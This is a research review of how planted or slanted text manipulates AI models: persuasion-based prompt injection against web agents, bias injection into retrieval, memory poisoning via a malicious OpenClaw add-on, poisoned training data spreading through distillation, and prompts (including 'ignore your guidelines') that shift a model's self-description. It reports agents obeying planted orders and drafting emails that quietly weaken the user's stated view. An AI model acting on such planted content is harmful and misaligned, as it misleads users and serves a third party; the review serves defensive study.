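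Across the 15 combinations of model and task, higher accuracy on clean text went with a higher attack success rate (correlation 0.62). Liu and colleagues suggest that models solve easy tasks through shortcuts, which a planted shortcut can readily replace. There were only three tasks, so some other feature of the easier ones could produce the same pattern.

All three tasks also have only two possible answers, so moving the model off the correct one always counts as a flip. A product comparison has more possible outcomes and may draw on several sources that disagree. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended writing, multi-step agents or models with different training.

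### Persuasion around an order

Planted text can also combine an order with a reason to obey it. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such combinations on copies of six popular websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, and planted text in places that outsiders can edit.

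Each text told the agent to click a button or link. The reason given for clicking used one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven persuasion principles, such as authority or social proof (the claim that others are doing the same). Each text also used one of five known techniques for manipulating language models. This gave 35 texts and 630 combinations of text and task for each model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked.

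| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average success rate was 25%. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate may reflect an inability to carry out planted orders rather than resistance to them, since it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-5's 13% is better evidence of resistance because it also did best on the ordinary tasks. All six models came out in 2025.

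Social proof was the most successful persuasion principle, and unity, an appeal to shared identity, was the least successful. Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of all successful attacks, but each principle appeared in 540 runs, so the counts give success rates of about 32% and 18%. Among the manipulation techniques, an order to ignore previous instructions did worst, succeeding about 15% of the time. Planted reasoning steps succeeded about 30% of the time, so giving the agent a line of reasoning was about twice as likely to work as openly telling it to drop its instructions.

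All 35 texts used a persuasion principle, so the benchmark can't show how much persuasion added to a bare request to click. Other features had larger effects than the choice of principle. In a controlled comparison on the copy of Gmail, with 35 matched pairs of texts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked 46% of buttons and 6% of links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of buttons and 9% of links.

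Korgul and colleagues also changed up to a fifth of the planted text's wording to refer to the agent's actual task. For example, a promise of access to "the content" might become a promise of access to the details of the meeting. The attack's success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% for a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% for a food-delivery task. The test was small, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. The starting rates are also puzzling, because they call these the two most vulnerable tasks, but both rates are far below the overall average of 25%.

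Still, the result makes sense if agents judge a planted step partly by its relevance to their task. A buyer's guide to comparing vacuum cleaners is already relevant, because the shopper asked for a comparison.

### Separating the wording from the request

The web-agent tests combined the framing and the order in a single text. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They gave models two harmless but contradictory requests, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity. Before the second request, they added a short phrase that changed the request's social weight but not its content. They wrote 400 such phrases, each 3 to 19 words long, and sorted them into 13 strategies under four mechanisms: hierarchy, social obligation, emotion and narrative.

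Without a phrase, the five open-weight models usually tried to satisfy both requests and followed only the second in 3.8% of cases. Adding a phrase raised that to 46.9%. Hierarchical phrases, which claimed authority or priority, had the largest effect (55.1%), and narrative phrases, such as hypothetical scenarios, had the smallest (37.8%).

Geng and colleagues also tested meaningless filler of similar length, which raised the rate to 26.3%. On average, then, filler accounts for 22 or 23 of the roughly 43 percentage points by which the rate rose. Social meaning, to which they attribute the effect, accounts for only the remaining 20 or so. The split varies by model. The two Qwen models sometimes treated the filler as a heading for the second request, which inflated their filler rates. In Kimi-K2, filler raised the rate from 2% to 12%, and meaningful phrases raised it to 40%.

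Some of the strongest phrases also go beyond framing. "Make this the sole focus right now" leaves the content of the second request unchanged but orders the model to drop the first. A claim that the request has executive sponsorship is closer to framing, since it gives a reason to prioritize the request and leaves the model to draw the conclusion.

The ranking of strategies was similar across the five models, but it doesn't match the results from web agents. Social proof was among the weakest strategies in Geng and colleagues' study but the most successful in Korgul and colleagues'. The two teams used different models and phrases, and one measured clicks while the other measured a choice between writing tasks. A defence that looks for particular persuasion techniques could therefore miss the ones that work best in a new setting.

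Geng and colleagues found that short cues can change how much weight a model gives a request. Every phrase they tested was in the user's own message, where a model has good reason to take a claim of urgency seriously. The same cues might not work from a web page, where a model should give them less weight.

### Leading questions from the user

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) also places the framing in the user's message, but its benchmark, FramingQA, measures factual answers. The benchmark has 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics, and over 54,000 slanted questions about them. A question might ask whether a case belongs to consumer law when the correct answer is that it concerns court procedure. The facts of each case stay the same however the question is slanted.

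Nine open-weight models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the text questions. They scored 55% to 62% on neutral multiple-choice questions, 70% to 90% when the question named the correct option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Seven of the models did worse on the misleading questions than on the neutral ones, and the other two did slightly better.

Kim and colleagues also report a strict score, which credits a model with a case only if it answers every version correctly. In the yes/no format, all nine models scored 0%. The score is extremely demanding because each case came with at least 54 yes/no questions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass at most about 58% of the cases. The models' average yes/no accuracy was only 52% to 61%, when always answering "yes" would score 50%. Models this close to guessing had almost no chance of answering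 every version of a case correctly, with or without framing.

In the multiple-choice results, larger models in the same family were more consistent. The share of cases in which a model withstood every misleading question about a given wrong option rose from 18% to 39% between the smallest and largest Gemma models, and from 23% to 52% between the two Llama models. Even the best model gave way to at least one misleading question in about half the cases.

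One part of the benchmark appears to come closer to a slanted web page. It adds a one-sided premise to a neutral question, much as the buyer's guide draws attention to noise. Models scored 67% to 85% on multiple-choice questions with a misleading premise, higher than on neutral questions. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are good at resisting slanted evidence, because the premise can change the question. In one of the paper's examples, the expected answer to whether a case concerns the courts changes from yes to no when the question offers the customer's dissatisfaction as the basis. The model must then judge whether that dissatisfaction supports the conclusion.

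FramingQA measures sensitivity to how users phrase their questions, and a third party usually can't choose that phrasing. The models also had to answer without a chain of thought, and Kim and colleagues didn't test closed models on the text questions.

### Semantic manipulation in the AI Agent Traps taxonomy

In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *AI Agent Traps* on the preprint site SSRN. The paper sorts hostile web content into six classes by target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the behaviour of groups of agents, and the human who oversees the agent. Attacks of the kind described here belong to the broader class aimed at reasoning, called semantic manipulation, which corrupts an agent's reasoning without overt commands.

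The Criteria Attack is an example of planted text that can change a conclusion without giving an order, especially in the version without fabricated reasoning. The web-agent benchmark is only a partial example, because its texts combine persuasion with instructions to click. The other two studies measure a sensitivity that such attacks could exploit.

Franklin and colleagues support the class with evidence of very different kinds:

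| Claim | Basis in the paper |
|---|---|
| Wording and source cues change a model's judgements | Experiments on language models |
| Emotional material changes an agent's choices | An experiment with shopping agents |
| Superlatives on a web page slant a model's summary | Inference from human framing effects and general findings on bias in models |
| An educational or testing pretext gets harmful text past a checking model | Studies of jailbreaks |
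| Circulating stories about a model's personality shape its behaviour | Social theory and reported incidents |

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on wording. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Shafiei and colleagues in which models solved logically equivalent maths problems that used the words "more", "less" or "equal", and their answers shifted in the direction of the word. They also cite a study by Germani and Spitale in which models judged the same text differently when it carried a different author's name. The relevant content stayed the same in both cases, so the framing is a plausible cause of the change.

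The agents in the shopping experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues are closer to the kind that a web page might influence. When they read distressing stories before shopping for groceries on a budget, they chose less nutritious baskets. This shows that irrelevant emotional text can affect a practical choice, but not that an attacker could use it to steer an agent towards a particular product.

Franklin and colleagues' own example comes closer to that aim. In it, a page repeats phrases such as "the industry-standard solution", which makes the model's summary more favourable. They report no experiment on this example. They argue from the human framing effect, in which people's decisions change with how a choice is presented, and from evidence that language models show similar biases. That makes the example plausible, but we can't tell from a general bias how many superlatives would change a summary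 or whether a second source would cancel the effect.

The claim about reviewing models also goes beyond its evidence. Some agents use a second model to review proposed actions, and Franklin and colleagues argue that a malicious page could fool it by describing a phishing attempt as a security exercise. The studies they cite mainly concern people who type such pretexts into a chat themselves. A reviewing model that sees the page, the user's request and the proposed action has more information, so it might do better. These pretexts also accompany malicious instructions, so this part of the class still involves orders.

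The last claim in the table is that stories about a model's personality reach the model and make it behave as they describe. The paper's name for this is persona hyperstition. Most of the support for it is by analogy with theories of how labels change people and how expectations move markets. A later section examines the evidence from language models.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper, however, describes the traps aimed at groups of agents and at human overseers as more theoretical. For semantic manipulation, a proof of concept may show only that a model is sensitive to wording, not that a stranger's web page can produce a chosen conclusion. The Decoder also reports that many trap types have no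 standard benchmark, so it is unclear how well the agents already in use would withstand them.

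## How does slanted material in search results, documents and memory shift what a model says?

A model that answers from retrieved text reads only a small part of what has been written on a subject. A third party who can influence which passages it reads can change its conclusion without telling it anything false. Suppose a shopping assistant is comparing two vacuum cleaners, and the maker of one replaces its buyer's guide with five accurate articles about noise. If the assistant reads only those five articles, it has no information about the other machine's suction. Checking the articles for errors wouldn't help, because the missing information is on a page the assistant didn't retrieve.

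### Crowding out the other side

Wu and Saxena (2025) studied attacks of this kind in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. They call the attack bias injection, also known as Epistemic Bias Injection. The attacker picks an open-ended question and a side, then adds passages that argue for that side to the collection the model draws on, for example by publishing web pages. The passages are meant to be accurate, and they contain no instructions. The attacker can't see the collection's other passages, the search software's settings or the model's parameters.

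The attack exploits the way retrieval ranks text. Software converts the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. About 90% of the planted passages matched the question more closely than the genuine pages did. The model received only five passages, so each planted one among them could push out a genuine one.

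### A score for the stance of a text

To measure how far answers moved, Wu and Saxena needed a number for the side a text takes. They obtained it in four steps:

1. A language model writes eight articles that answer the question from contrasting viewpoints.
2. An encoder turns each article into an embedding.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the eight embeddings differ most. This direction stands for the main disagreement.
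4. The embedding of any other text is projected onto that direction, which gives a single number, the polarization score:

$$\text{PS}(d) = u^{\top} E(d)$$

Here *d* is the text, *E(d)* is its embedding and *u* is the direction from the third step. Positive and negative scores correspond to opposing sides, and scores near zero are neutral. The effect of an attack is the distance between the scores of the two answers:

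$$\Delta \text{PS} = |\text{PS}(a_{\text{attacked}}) - \text{PS}(a_{\text{unattacked}})|$$

Wu and Saxena report the shift in an answer's score as a percentage of how far scores typically are from zero (neutral) without an attack. If that distance is 0.06, an answer that scores 0.05 without planted passages and −0.07 with them has shifted by 0.12, or 200%.

The score works on any question without a list of positions prepared in advance. But it is based on differences in wording, not on people's judgements of stance, so if the eight articles on a question differ mainly in tone or subtopic, the score will measure that instead. It also doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the shift or be persuaded by it.

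### How far the answers moved

Wu and Saxena ran their main tests on 452 open-ended questions with a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. They planted one, five or ten passages per question, with separate runs for each side. In each run, they gave the model the top five results. The ranges in the table cover both sides.

| Planted passages | Planted share of the five results | Shift, Llama-3-8B | Shift, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Shift, GPT-4.1 |
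|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19–20% | 79–100% | 67–92% | 36–40% |
| 5 | 92–93% | 132–179% | 125–203% | 115–185% |
| 10 | 97–98% | 140–178% | 132–203% | 122–201% |

Relevant Wikipedia pages made up 64% of the top five results without an attack, but only 6% or 7% with five planted passages. The model then had almost nothing but the planted passages to answer from, so these runs don't show it dismissing the opposing case.

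The runs with one planted passage are a better test of how a model weighs slanted evidence, since the other four passages were genuine. In those runs, GPT-4.1 shifted about half as much as the two smaller models. The paper concludes that models remain "similarly vulnerable" whatever their size, which fits the runs with five or ten passages but not the runs with one. Size may not explain GPT-4.1's smaller shift, because the three models also come from different developers.

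Slanted passages can shift an answer even when they are a minority of the results, so crowding out other passages is only part of the explanation. Wu and Saxena also tried two retrieval methods that avoid picking several similar passages. With five or ten passages planted, these methods held the planted share to 21% to 29% of the results, but the DeepSeek model's answers still shifted by 68% to 139%.

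The shifts occurred even though all the models were told to weigh the arguments and evidence and to think critically. Every run included this instruction, so there is no way to tell from these tests whether it helped. It could have made the shifts worse, because it also told the model to form its own conclusion and not simply list what the passages said. A model that must reach a conclusion after reading five articles for one side will probably agree with them. An instruction to describe the range of views and point out what the passages leave out might work better, but it would need its own test.

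The attack's effect varied across collections. On Reddit conversations, five or ten planted passages shifted answers by only 31% to 38%. Reddit had many more genuine passages for each question, which may have made them harder to displace. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, answers shifted by 454%, but this was only about 0.06 on the underlying score because the unattacked answers were so close to neutral. The shift in the main tests was 125%, or about 0.075.

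Some HotpotQA questions had a fixed answer, such as whether two film directors had the same nationality. Wu and Saxena had a language model rewrite these as open questions, for example about how the directors' backgrounds shaped their films. Accurate passages can't easily change the answer to a question about nationality, but they can change which influences an essay on film-making emphasises. The attack therefore targets matters of judgement, where a shifted answer may not be an error.

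### Were the planted passages true?

Wu and Saxena compared the planted passages with genuine ones using WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker that rates each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. About 70% of the sentences in each group were rated as lacking enough information. Among the rest, WikiCheck rated as supported 73% of the planted sentences on one side, 79% of those on the other, and 63% of the genuine ones.

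This shows that WikiCheck can't pick out the planted passages. It is weaker evidence that they were true, because WikiCheck refutes over a third of the sentences it can assess in genuine passages. Many of those refutations are mistakes, partly because it reads each sentence without its context. Wu and Saxena write that they designed the prompt for the planted passages to keep them factual, but the prompt in the appendix asks for a persuasive article with a given stance and doesn't mention accuracy. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from false statements.

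An experiment with real people's comments better isolates the effect of selection. In *MEMORY Wins All*, prepared for a 2027 conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues collected 30 Reddit discussions in each of four subject areas. An agent summarised the comments, stored the summary and then answered a question about the topic. Its answers took the side the researchers were tracking 45.0% of the time when it had stored nothing, 55.0% when it had summarised all the comments, and 73.3% when it had summarised only the comments on that side.

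The researchers didn't write any of these comments. Between the second and third conditions, they changed only which comments the agent kept, and the rate rose by 18 points. The 10-point rise between the first two conditions is less certain because 120 discussions is a small sample. The experiment shows that selecting among genuine texts can change what an agent says, but it still doesn't test purely true material, since the comments were opinions and nobody checked their accuracy.

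### One, three or five false passages in ten

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong conclusions, which a stance score can't do because open-ended questions have no agreed answer. Agents used a search tool to help them judge 150 claims that human fact-checkers had already rated. The tool returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were planted text that supported the wrong verdict. Unlike a purely slanted article, these passages argued for falsehoods that the agent could potentially detect.

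The planted text could mislead the model without repeating the false claim. One claim, which fact-checkers rated false, was that a 2020 New Zealand law allows controversial abortion methods. The planted passage stated that the law had removed abortion from the Crimes Act and did not prohibit particular procedures. GPT-4o combined these points and judged the claim true with high confidence.

Zhan and colleagues measured success by the drift rate, the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong, leaving out the claims on which it declined to give a verdict:

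$$\text{DR} = \Pr(r \neq y \mid r \neq \bot)$$

Here *r* is the agent's verdict, *y* is the correct verdict and ⊥ is an abstention. If an agent abstains on 20 of 100 claims, gets 48 right and gets 32 wrong, its drift rate is 32 out of the 80 it answered, or 40%.

Abstentions therefore don't count as failures, which is reasonable, since an agent that abstains hasn't adopted the false claim. But they also shrink the denominator. If the same agent abstained on another 20 claims that it would have judged correctly, its drift rate would rise to 32/60, or 53%, with no extra errors. Drift rates are therefore easiest to interpret alongside the number of abstentions. Drift rates also include mistakes the agent would have made anyway, which Liu and colleagues' attack success rate excludes.

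| Agent | Errors without an attack | 1 planted passage in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

A single planted passage raised the overall rate by 32 points, and four more raised it by another 18. So an attacker doesn't need to control most of the search results, at least when the planted text addresses the claim directly. If the other nine passages don't discuss the exact claim, the planted passage may be the only relevant evidence the agent has. The agents also had no independent source to check against, so these rates may overstate the risk for an agent that can compare several sources.

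Beyond three planted passages, the overall rate barely changes, which Zhan and colleagues describe as early saturation. But individual models differed. DeepSeek-V3's rate kept rising, which suggests that repetition has more effect on some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was somewhat lower with five passages than with three, which might mean that it treated a cluster of similar passages as suspect, though the drop could also be chance.

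### Neutral wording worked best

Zhan and colleagues also wrote the planted text in three styles: academic, with citations and statistics; plain, like a news agency report; and hedged, informal rumour. The news-agency style had the highest average drift rate, at 54.8%, followed by the academic style at 42.4% and rumour at 36.9%, and it ranked first for each of the five agents. The researchers had expected authoritative language to be the most convincing.

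Zhan and colleagues think training has led models to discount openly persuasive text but accept neutral-sounding facts. That would explain the result, but the three versions differed in more than persuasiveness. For instance, the academic version added citations and figures, which an agent might have treated as implausible.

In a further experiment, Zhan and colleagues varied only how certain a claim sounded, such as "results suggest" against "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the hedged wording and 6.8% in the confident wording. For false claims the error rates were similar, at 43.1% and 45.7%. They conclude that models penalize honest expressions of uncertainty, and that an attacker could discredit a true claim just by hedging it.

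This would be the purest form of injected framing, but the sample is very small. The percentages imply that each agent judged about 15 true claims or fewer in each wording, so the doubling is from roughly five errors to ten. The extra errors all came from Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Hedging made no difference to how the other agents judged true claims, except that Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better with the hedged versions.

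The five agents in the main tests use models from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and planted five out of ten passages.

| Newer model | Drift rate | Earlier model from the same developer | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 46.5% | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | None tested | – |
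| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% |

For all four developers with a model in both groups, the newer models did better. Each newer model completed only 81 to 99 runs, so its true rate could be about 10 points higher or lower, and the order of models with similar rates is unreliable. Even the best newer model was wrong in about a quarter of the cases where it gave a verdict.

### From a social feed into memory

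In the tests above, the slanted text is in the model's input when it answers. But a slant saved to an agent's memory, like the shopping assistant's note about quietness, can remain after its source is gone.

Seo and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent on a user's own computer. The agent reads popular discussions on a social network every day, summarises them for the user and saves some of the results in a memory file. In later sessions, the software adds that file to the system prompt, so a stranger's comment that first arrived as tool output can reappear labelled as system text.

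The attacker posts comments that express an opinion on a chosen topic and contain no instructions. The attack also depends on the user installing an add-on, published by the attacker, that summarises the feed. This add-on picks out the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and has the agent save them, along with a note on which future decisions they are relevant to.

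Another model, GPT-5.4, rated each later answer +1 if it supported the target, 0 if neutral and −1 if it opposed the target. Five of the paper's authors checked 5,160 of these ratings and agreed with 94.2% of them. The success rate is the share of answers that match the stored slant. For example, if the attacker wants support for a brand, only answers rated +1 count.

The questions covered 50 choices between rival brands, 100 rumours about celebrities' relationships, 100 US policy issues and 100 contests between political candidates. Some of the planted comments about celebrities described invented sightings. The table gives the average over the four areas.

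| Model | Answers matching the slant, clean memory | Answers matching the slant, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26.6% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 12.9% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 91.0% |

Much of the change came from models that had been neutral. On the policy questions, MiniMax-M2.7 gave neutral answers 95% of the time with a clean memory and 5% of the time after the attack. Sonnet 4.6 matched the slant in 3.5% of its policy answers before the attack and 95.5% after it.

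GPT-5.5 has a higher starting rate because it took sides more often before the attack. On the celebrity rumours, 49% of its answers agreed with the slant and 49% disagreed before anything was stored. The attack raised its average by 49 points, compared with 82 points for Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.5 had less room to rise. The attack closed about 85% of the gap between GPT-5.5's starting rate and 100%, compared with about 98% for Sonnet. GPT-5.5 was therefore somewhat more resistant, but by much less than the difference in points suggests.

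### What the add-on contributed

Seo and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model on which the full attack worked best.

| Condition | Brands | Celebrities | Policy | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 27% | 45% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Planted comments, ordinary summarising | 22% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Add-on saves the planted comments | 83% | 14% | 85% | 84.5% |
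| Add-on also saves a note on relevance | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

When the agent summarised the feed in the ordinary way, the planted comments had almost no effect. In three of the four areas, its answers matched the slant less often than with a clean memory. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the many ordinary comments in the feed, which outweighed the planted ones. The match rate rose sharply only when the add-on controlled what the agent saved.

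Someone who controls which comments are selected can reach 98% with comments that look ordinary, but a stranger who posts slanted comments and hopes an honest summariser will pick them up is unlikely to get anywhere near that figure. The test with genuine Reddit discussions also suggests that selection matters, since the effect was much larger when the agent kept only one side's comments.

Saving a comment also wasn't always enough. For celebrity rumours, the rate stayed at 14% until the add-on included the note on relevance. The agent had the comment in memory but apparently didn't treat it as relevant to the question.

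The experiment ran on a private copy of a social network with no real users. It shows how the agent behaves after someone installs the add-on, but it doesn't measure how many people would install it.

### What the model already knows

Stored opinions influence a model less when it already has firm knowledge of the subject. Seo and colleagues planted records in a model's memory supporting 200 well-known conspiracy claims, such as claims about Adolf Hitler's death. With a clean memory, the model rejected 94.5% of the claims and supported one. With the planted records, it supported 28%, stayed neutral on 34.5% and rejected 37.5%.

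The 28% rate is far below the rates for brands and policies, so the model's prior knowledge did protect it. But rejections fell by more than half, and the slanted material also affects users who ask about a conspiracy theory and get a neutral answer.

When the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones but kept the structure of the claims, support rose to 63%. This suggests that the model had been relying on what it had learned in training about the people involved. A model would have no such knowledge of a new product or a little-known local candidate. The same may be true of the vacuum cleaners, unless the assistant's training data included reviews of both machines.

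### Summaries and drafts

The stored slant also affected tasks in which the user didn't ask for an opinion. Seo and colleagues had two models summarise 120 emails, a third of them supportive of the target, a third opposed and a third neutral. With a favourable slant in memory, 73% to 100% of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were favourable, depending on the subject area. GPT-5.5's rate was as low as 33.3% for celebrities and 50% for policy.

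Accurate summaries would score about 33%, because a third of the emails were favourable. GPT-5.5's result for celebrities is therefore what we would expect if the stored slant had no effect on its summaries. GPT-5.4 mini's results are far too high for that explanation.

When users asked for an email on a topic without giving their own view, 93.3% to 100% of the drafts from both models leaned towards the stored slant. When users stated a view opposite to the stored one, GPT-5.5 weakened the user's view in 86.7% to 100% of its drafts, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 60% of its drafts on brands and candidates. The recipient of such an email would take the weakened view for the user's own. GPT-5.5 resisted the slant when summarizing but not when drafting, possibly because a summary has a source text to stay close to, whereas a draft leaves the model to choose the arguments.

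### Slants that enter through training data

A third party can also slant a model before it goes into use, by adding slanted material to its training data. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such a model becomes the "teacher" in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from its answers. Companies use distillation to get much of a large model's ability at a lower running cost.

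The attacker in this study adds examples to the set of questions and answers used to train the larger model to follow instructions. Developers often buy such sets from outside suppliers, who employ many contractors, any of whom could slip in a few slanted answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model that summarises product reviews starts to recommend a particular shop.

With 25 planted examples in its training set (0.25% of the total), the teacher model gave slanted answers 69.4% of the time on the targeted task. The student model, trained on the teacher's answers, gave slanted answers 76.9% of the time, although the attacker had no access to its training. Someone inspecting the student's training data would find only answers from a model that the student's developer trusted.

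Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to spread a slant to as many tasks as possible. On tasks that weren't part of the distillation, the slant appeared about 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher. If the teacher's rate was very low, the student may still have given only a modest number of slanted answers.

The six kinds of slant in the study included phishing links and insecure code, which go well beyond framing. Narrative manipulation was the closest to an injected framing. A slant learned in training is spread across the model's parameters, so a user can't find and delete it as they could a line in a memory file.

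## How can outside framings change what a model says about itself?

It is easy to change how a language model describes itself because the context helps determine who "I" is. Before developers train a model as an assistant, it learns to continue all kinds of text, including diaries, interviews and novels, where "I" means whoever is speaking. Anthropic suggests on its Alignment Science Blog that such a model resembles an author or actor who can simulate many characters. Further training makes the assistant the default character, but a prompt can still bring out the others.

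The model also has little outside evidence to correct a wrong self-description. The shopping assistant can look up a vacuum cleaner's noise level, but it probably won't find a test of the guide's claim that the assistant favours famous brands. Claims about consciousness or feelings are even harder to check because researchers have no agreed test for either. The model then has to rely on what it learned to say in training and on what the conversation suggests.

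### Several answers from one model

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) measured how much the wording of a question changes a model's account of itself. She used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The table shows how the finished assistant answered five prompts, each sampled 25 times.

| Prompt | Claims consciousness or experience | Denies it | Other |
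|---|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same question, answered in one word without hedging | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| A researcher claims you have experiences. Is that right? | 0 | 22 | 3 |
| What is it like to be you? | 0 | 19 | 6 |

Asking for a single word doesn't suggest which word to choose, but it removed about a third of the denials. With 25 answers per prompt, the true shift could be from about 10 to 54 percentage points. The instruction to ignore guidelines had a much larger effect. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the same model described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river and morning birdsong.

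The researcher's claim is the closest of these prompts to an injected framing, because it reports an outsider's opinion of the model, but it had no visible effect. In another set of tests, Šekrst first told the model that it had no inner life and then asked about it, and denials rose from 58.8% to 92.0%. The first claim contradicted the model's trained answer and the second agreed with it, so this model may be easier to push towards what it already tends to say. The two tests used different question formats, which could also explain part of the difference.

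Šekrst then removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The model referred to itself as an AI in 5.2% of answers, down from 33.8%, and claimed to be conscious in 32.4% of replies to a plain question, up from 8.0%. The model's trained self-description seems to depend on a signal that the assistant is speaking. The application inserts these markers and a web page can't remove them, so this weakness matters mainly to people who run open models with their own software.

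OLMo's published training data show that the usual denial of consciousness comes from supervised fine-tuning, the second stage of training. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that developers chose for that stage, compared with 0.28 times per billion in the web text used as a proxy for the first stage. Later stages reduced how often the model claimed consciousness when asked directly, from 25.2% to 8.0%, but increased how often it did so after the instruction to ignore guidelines, from 12% to 76%.

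Larger assistants receive far more training in how to describe themselves than a one-billion-parameter model does, so these rates can't be generalized to them.

### Prompts that lead models to claim experience

In October 2025, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt reported a similar sensitivity in seven commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. Their main prompt, which didn't mention consciousness, told a model to keep its attention on its own act of focusing and to feed its output back into its input. After the model responded, they asked what direct subjective experience, if any, was present.

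They compared this with three controls, in which the model wrote a history of Rome, generated ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the final question. They ran each condition 50 times per model, and another language model judged whether the final answer reported an experience.

| Preparation before the question | Six other models | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on its own focusing | 66–100% | 100% |
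| Write a history of Rome | 0% | 82% |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 0–2% | 22% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

The contrast is very clear for six of the models, and the third row shows that raising the topic of consciousness isn't enough to produce the claims. Claude 4 Opus, however, reported experiences without any preparation and did so least often after the topic had come up explicitly. Berg and colleagues suggest that the word "consciousness" triggers a disclaimer Opus learned in training, and that prompts without the word avoid it.

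The main prompt also told models not to digress into abstract, third-person explanations, but the controls leave this instruction out. A standard denial such as "as an AI language model, I do not have experiences" is close to such an explanation, so part of the effect may come from ruling out the usual answer rather than from self-focus. A control that kept the instruction but had the model focus on something else would separate the two.

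Berg and colleagues also adjusted patterns in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B that correspond to deception and role-play. After the self-focus prompt, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when the researchers suppressed these patterns and in 16% when they amplified them. They think this suggests that models may be role-playing when they deny being conscious, not when they claim to be. Suppressing the patterns also made the model more truthful on a standard test of common misconceptions.

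Adjusting these patterns shows that they influence the answer, but not which answer is true. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reproduce human self-descriptions from its training data without representing this as role-play. Suppressing role-play wouldn't prevent that.

All of these prompts came in the user's message. A third party would have to place similar text in a document and rely on the model to act on it, which neither study tested.

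### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move away from its usual character gradually, without any one prompt that asks for it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call this persona drift and measure it in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built the measure in four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts.
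2. They kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role and averaged its activations over them, which gave a vector for each role.
3. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the vector for the normal assistant.

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here *R* is the set of roles the model fully adopted, each *h* with a bar is an average activation vector, and *v* is the Assistant Axis. Projecting the activations of a new answer onto *v* measures how close the model is to its default character.

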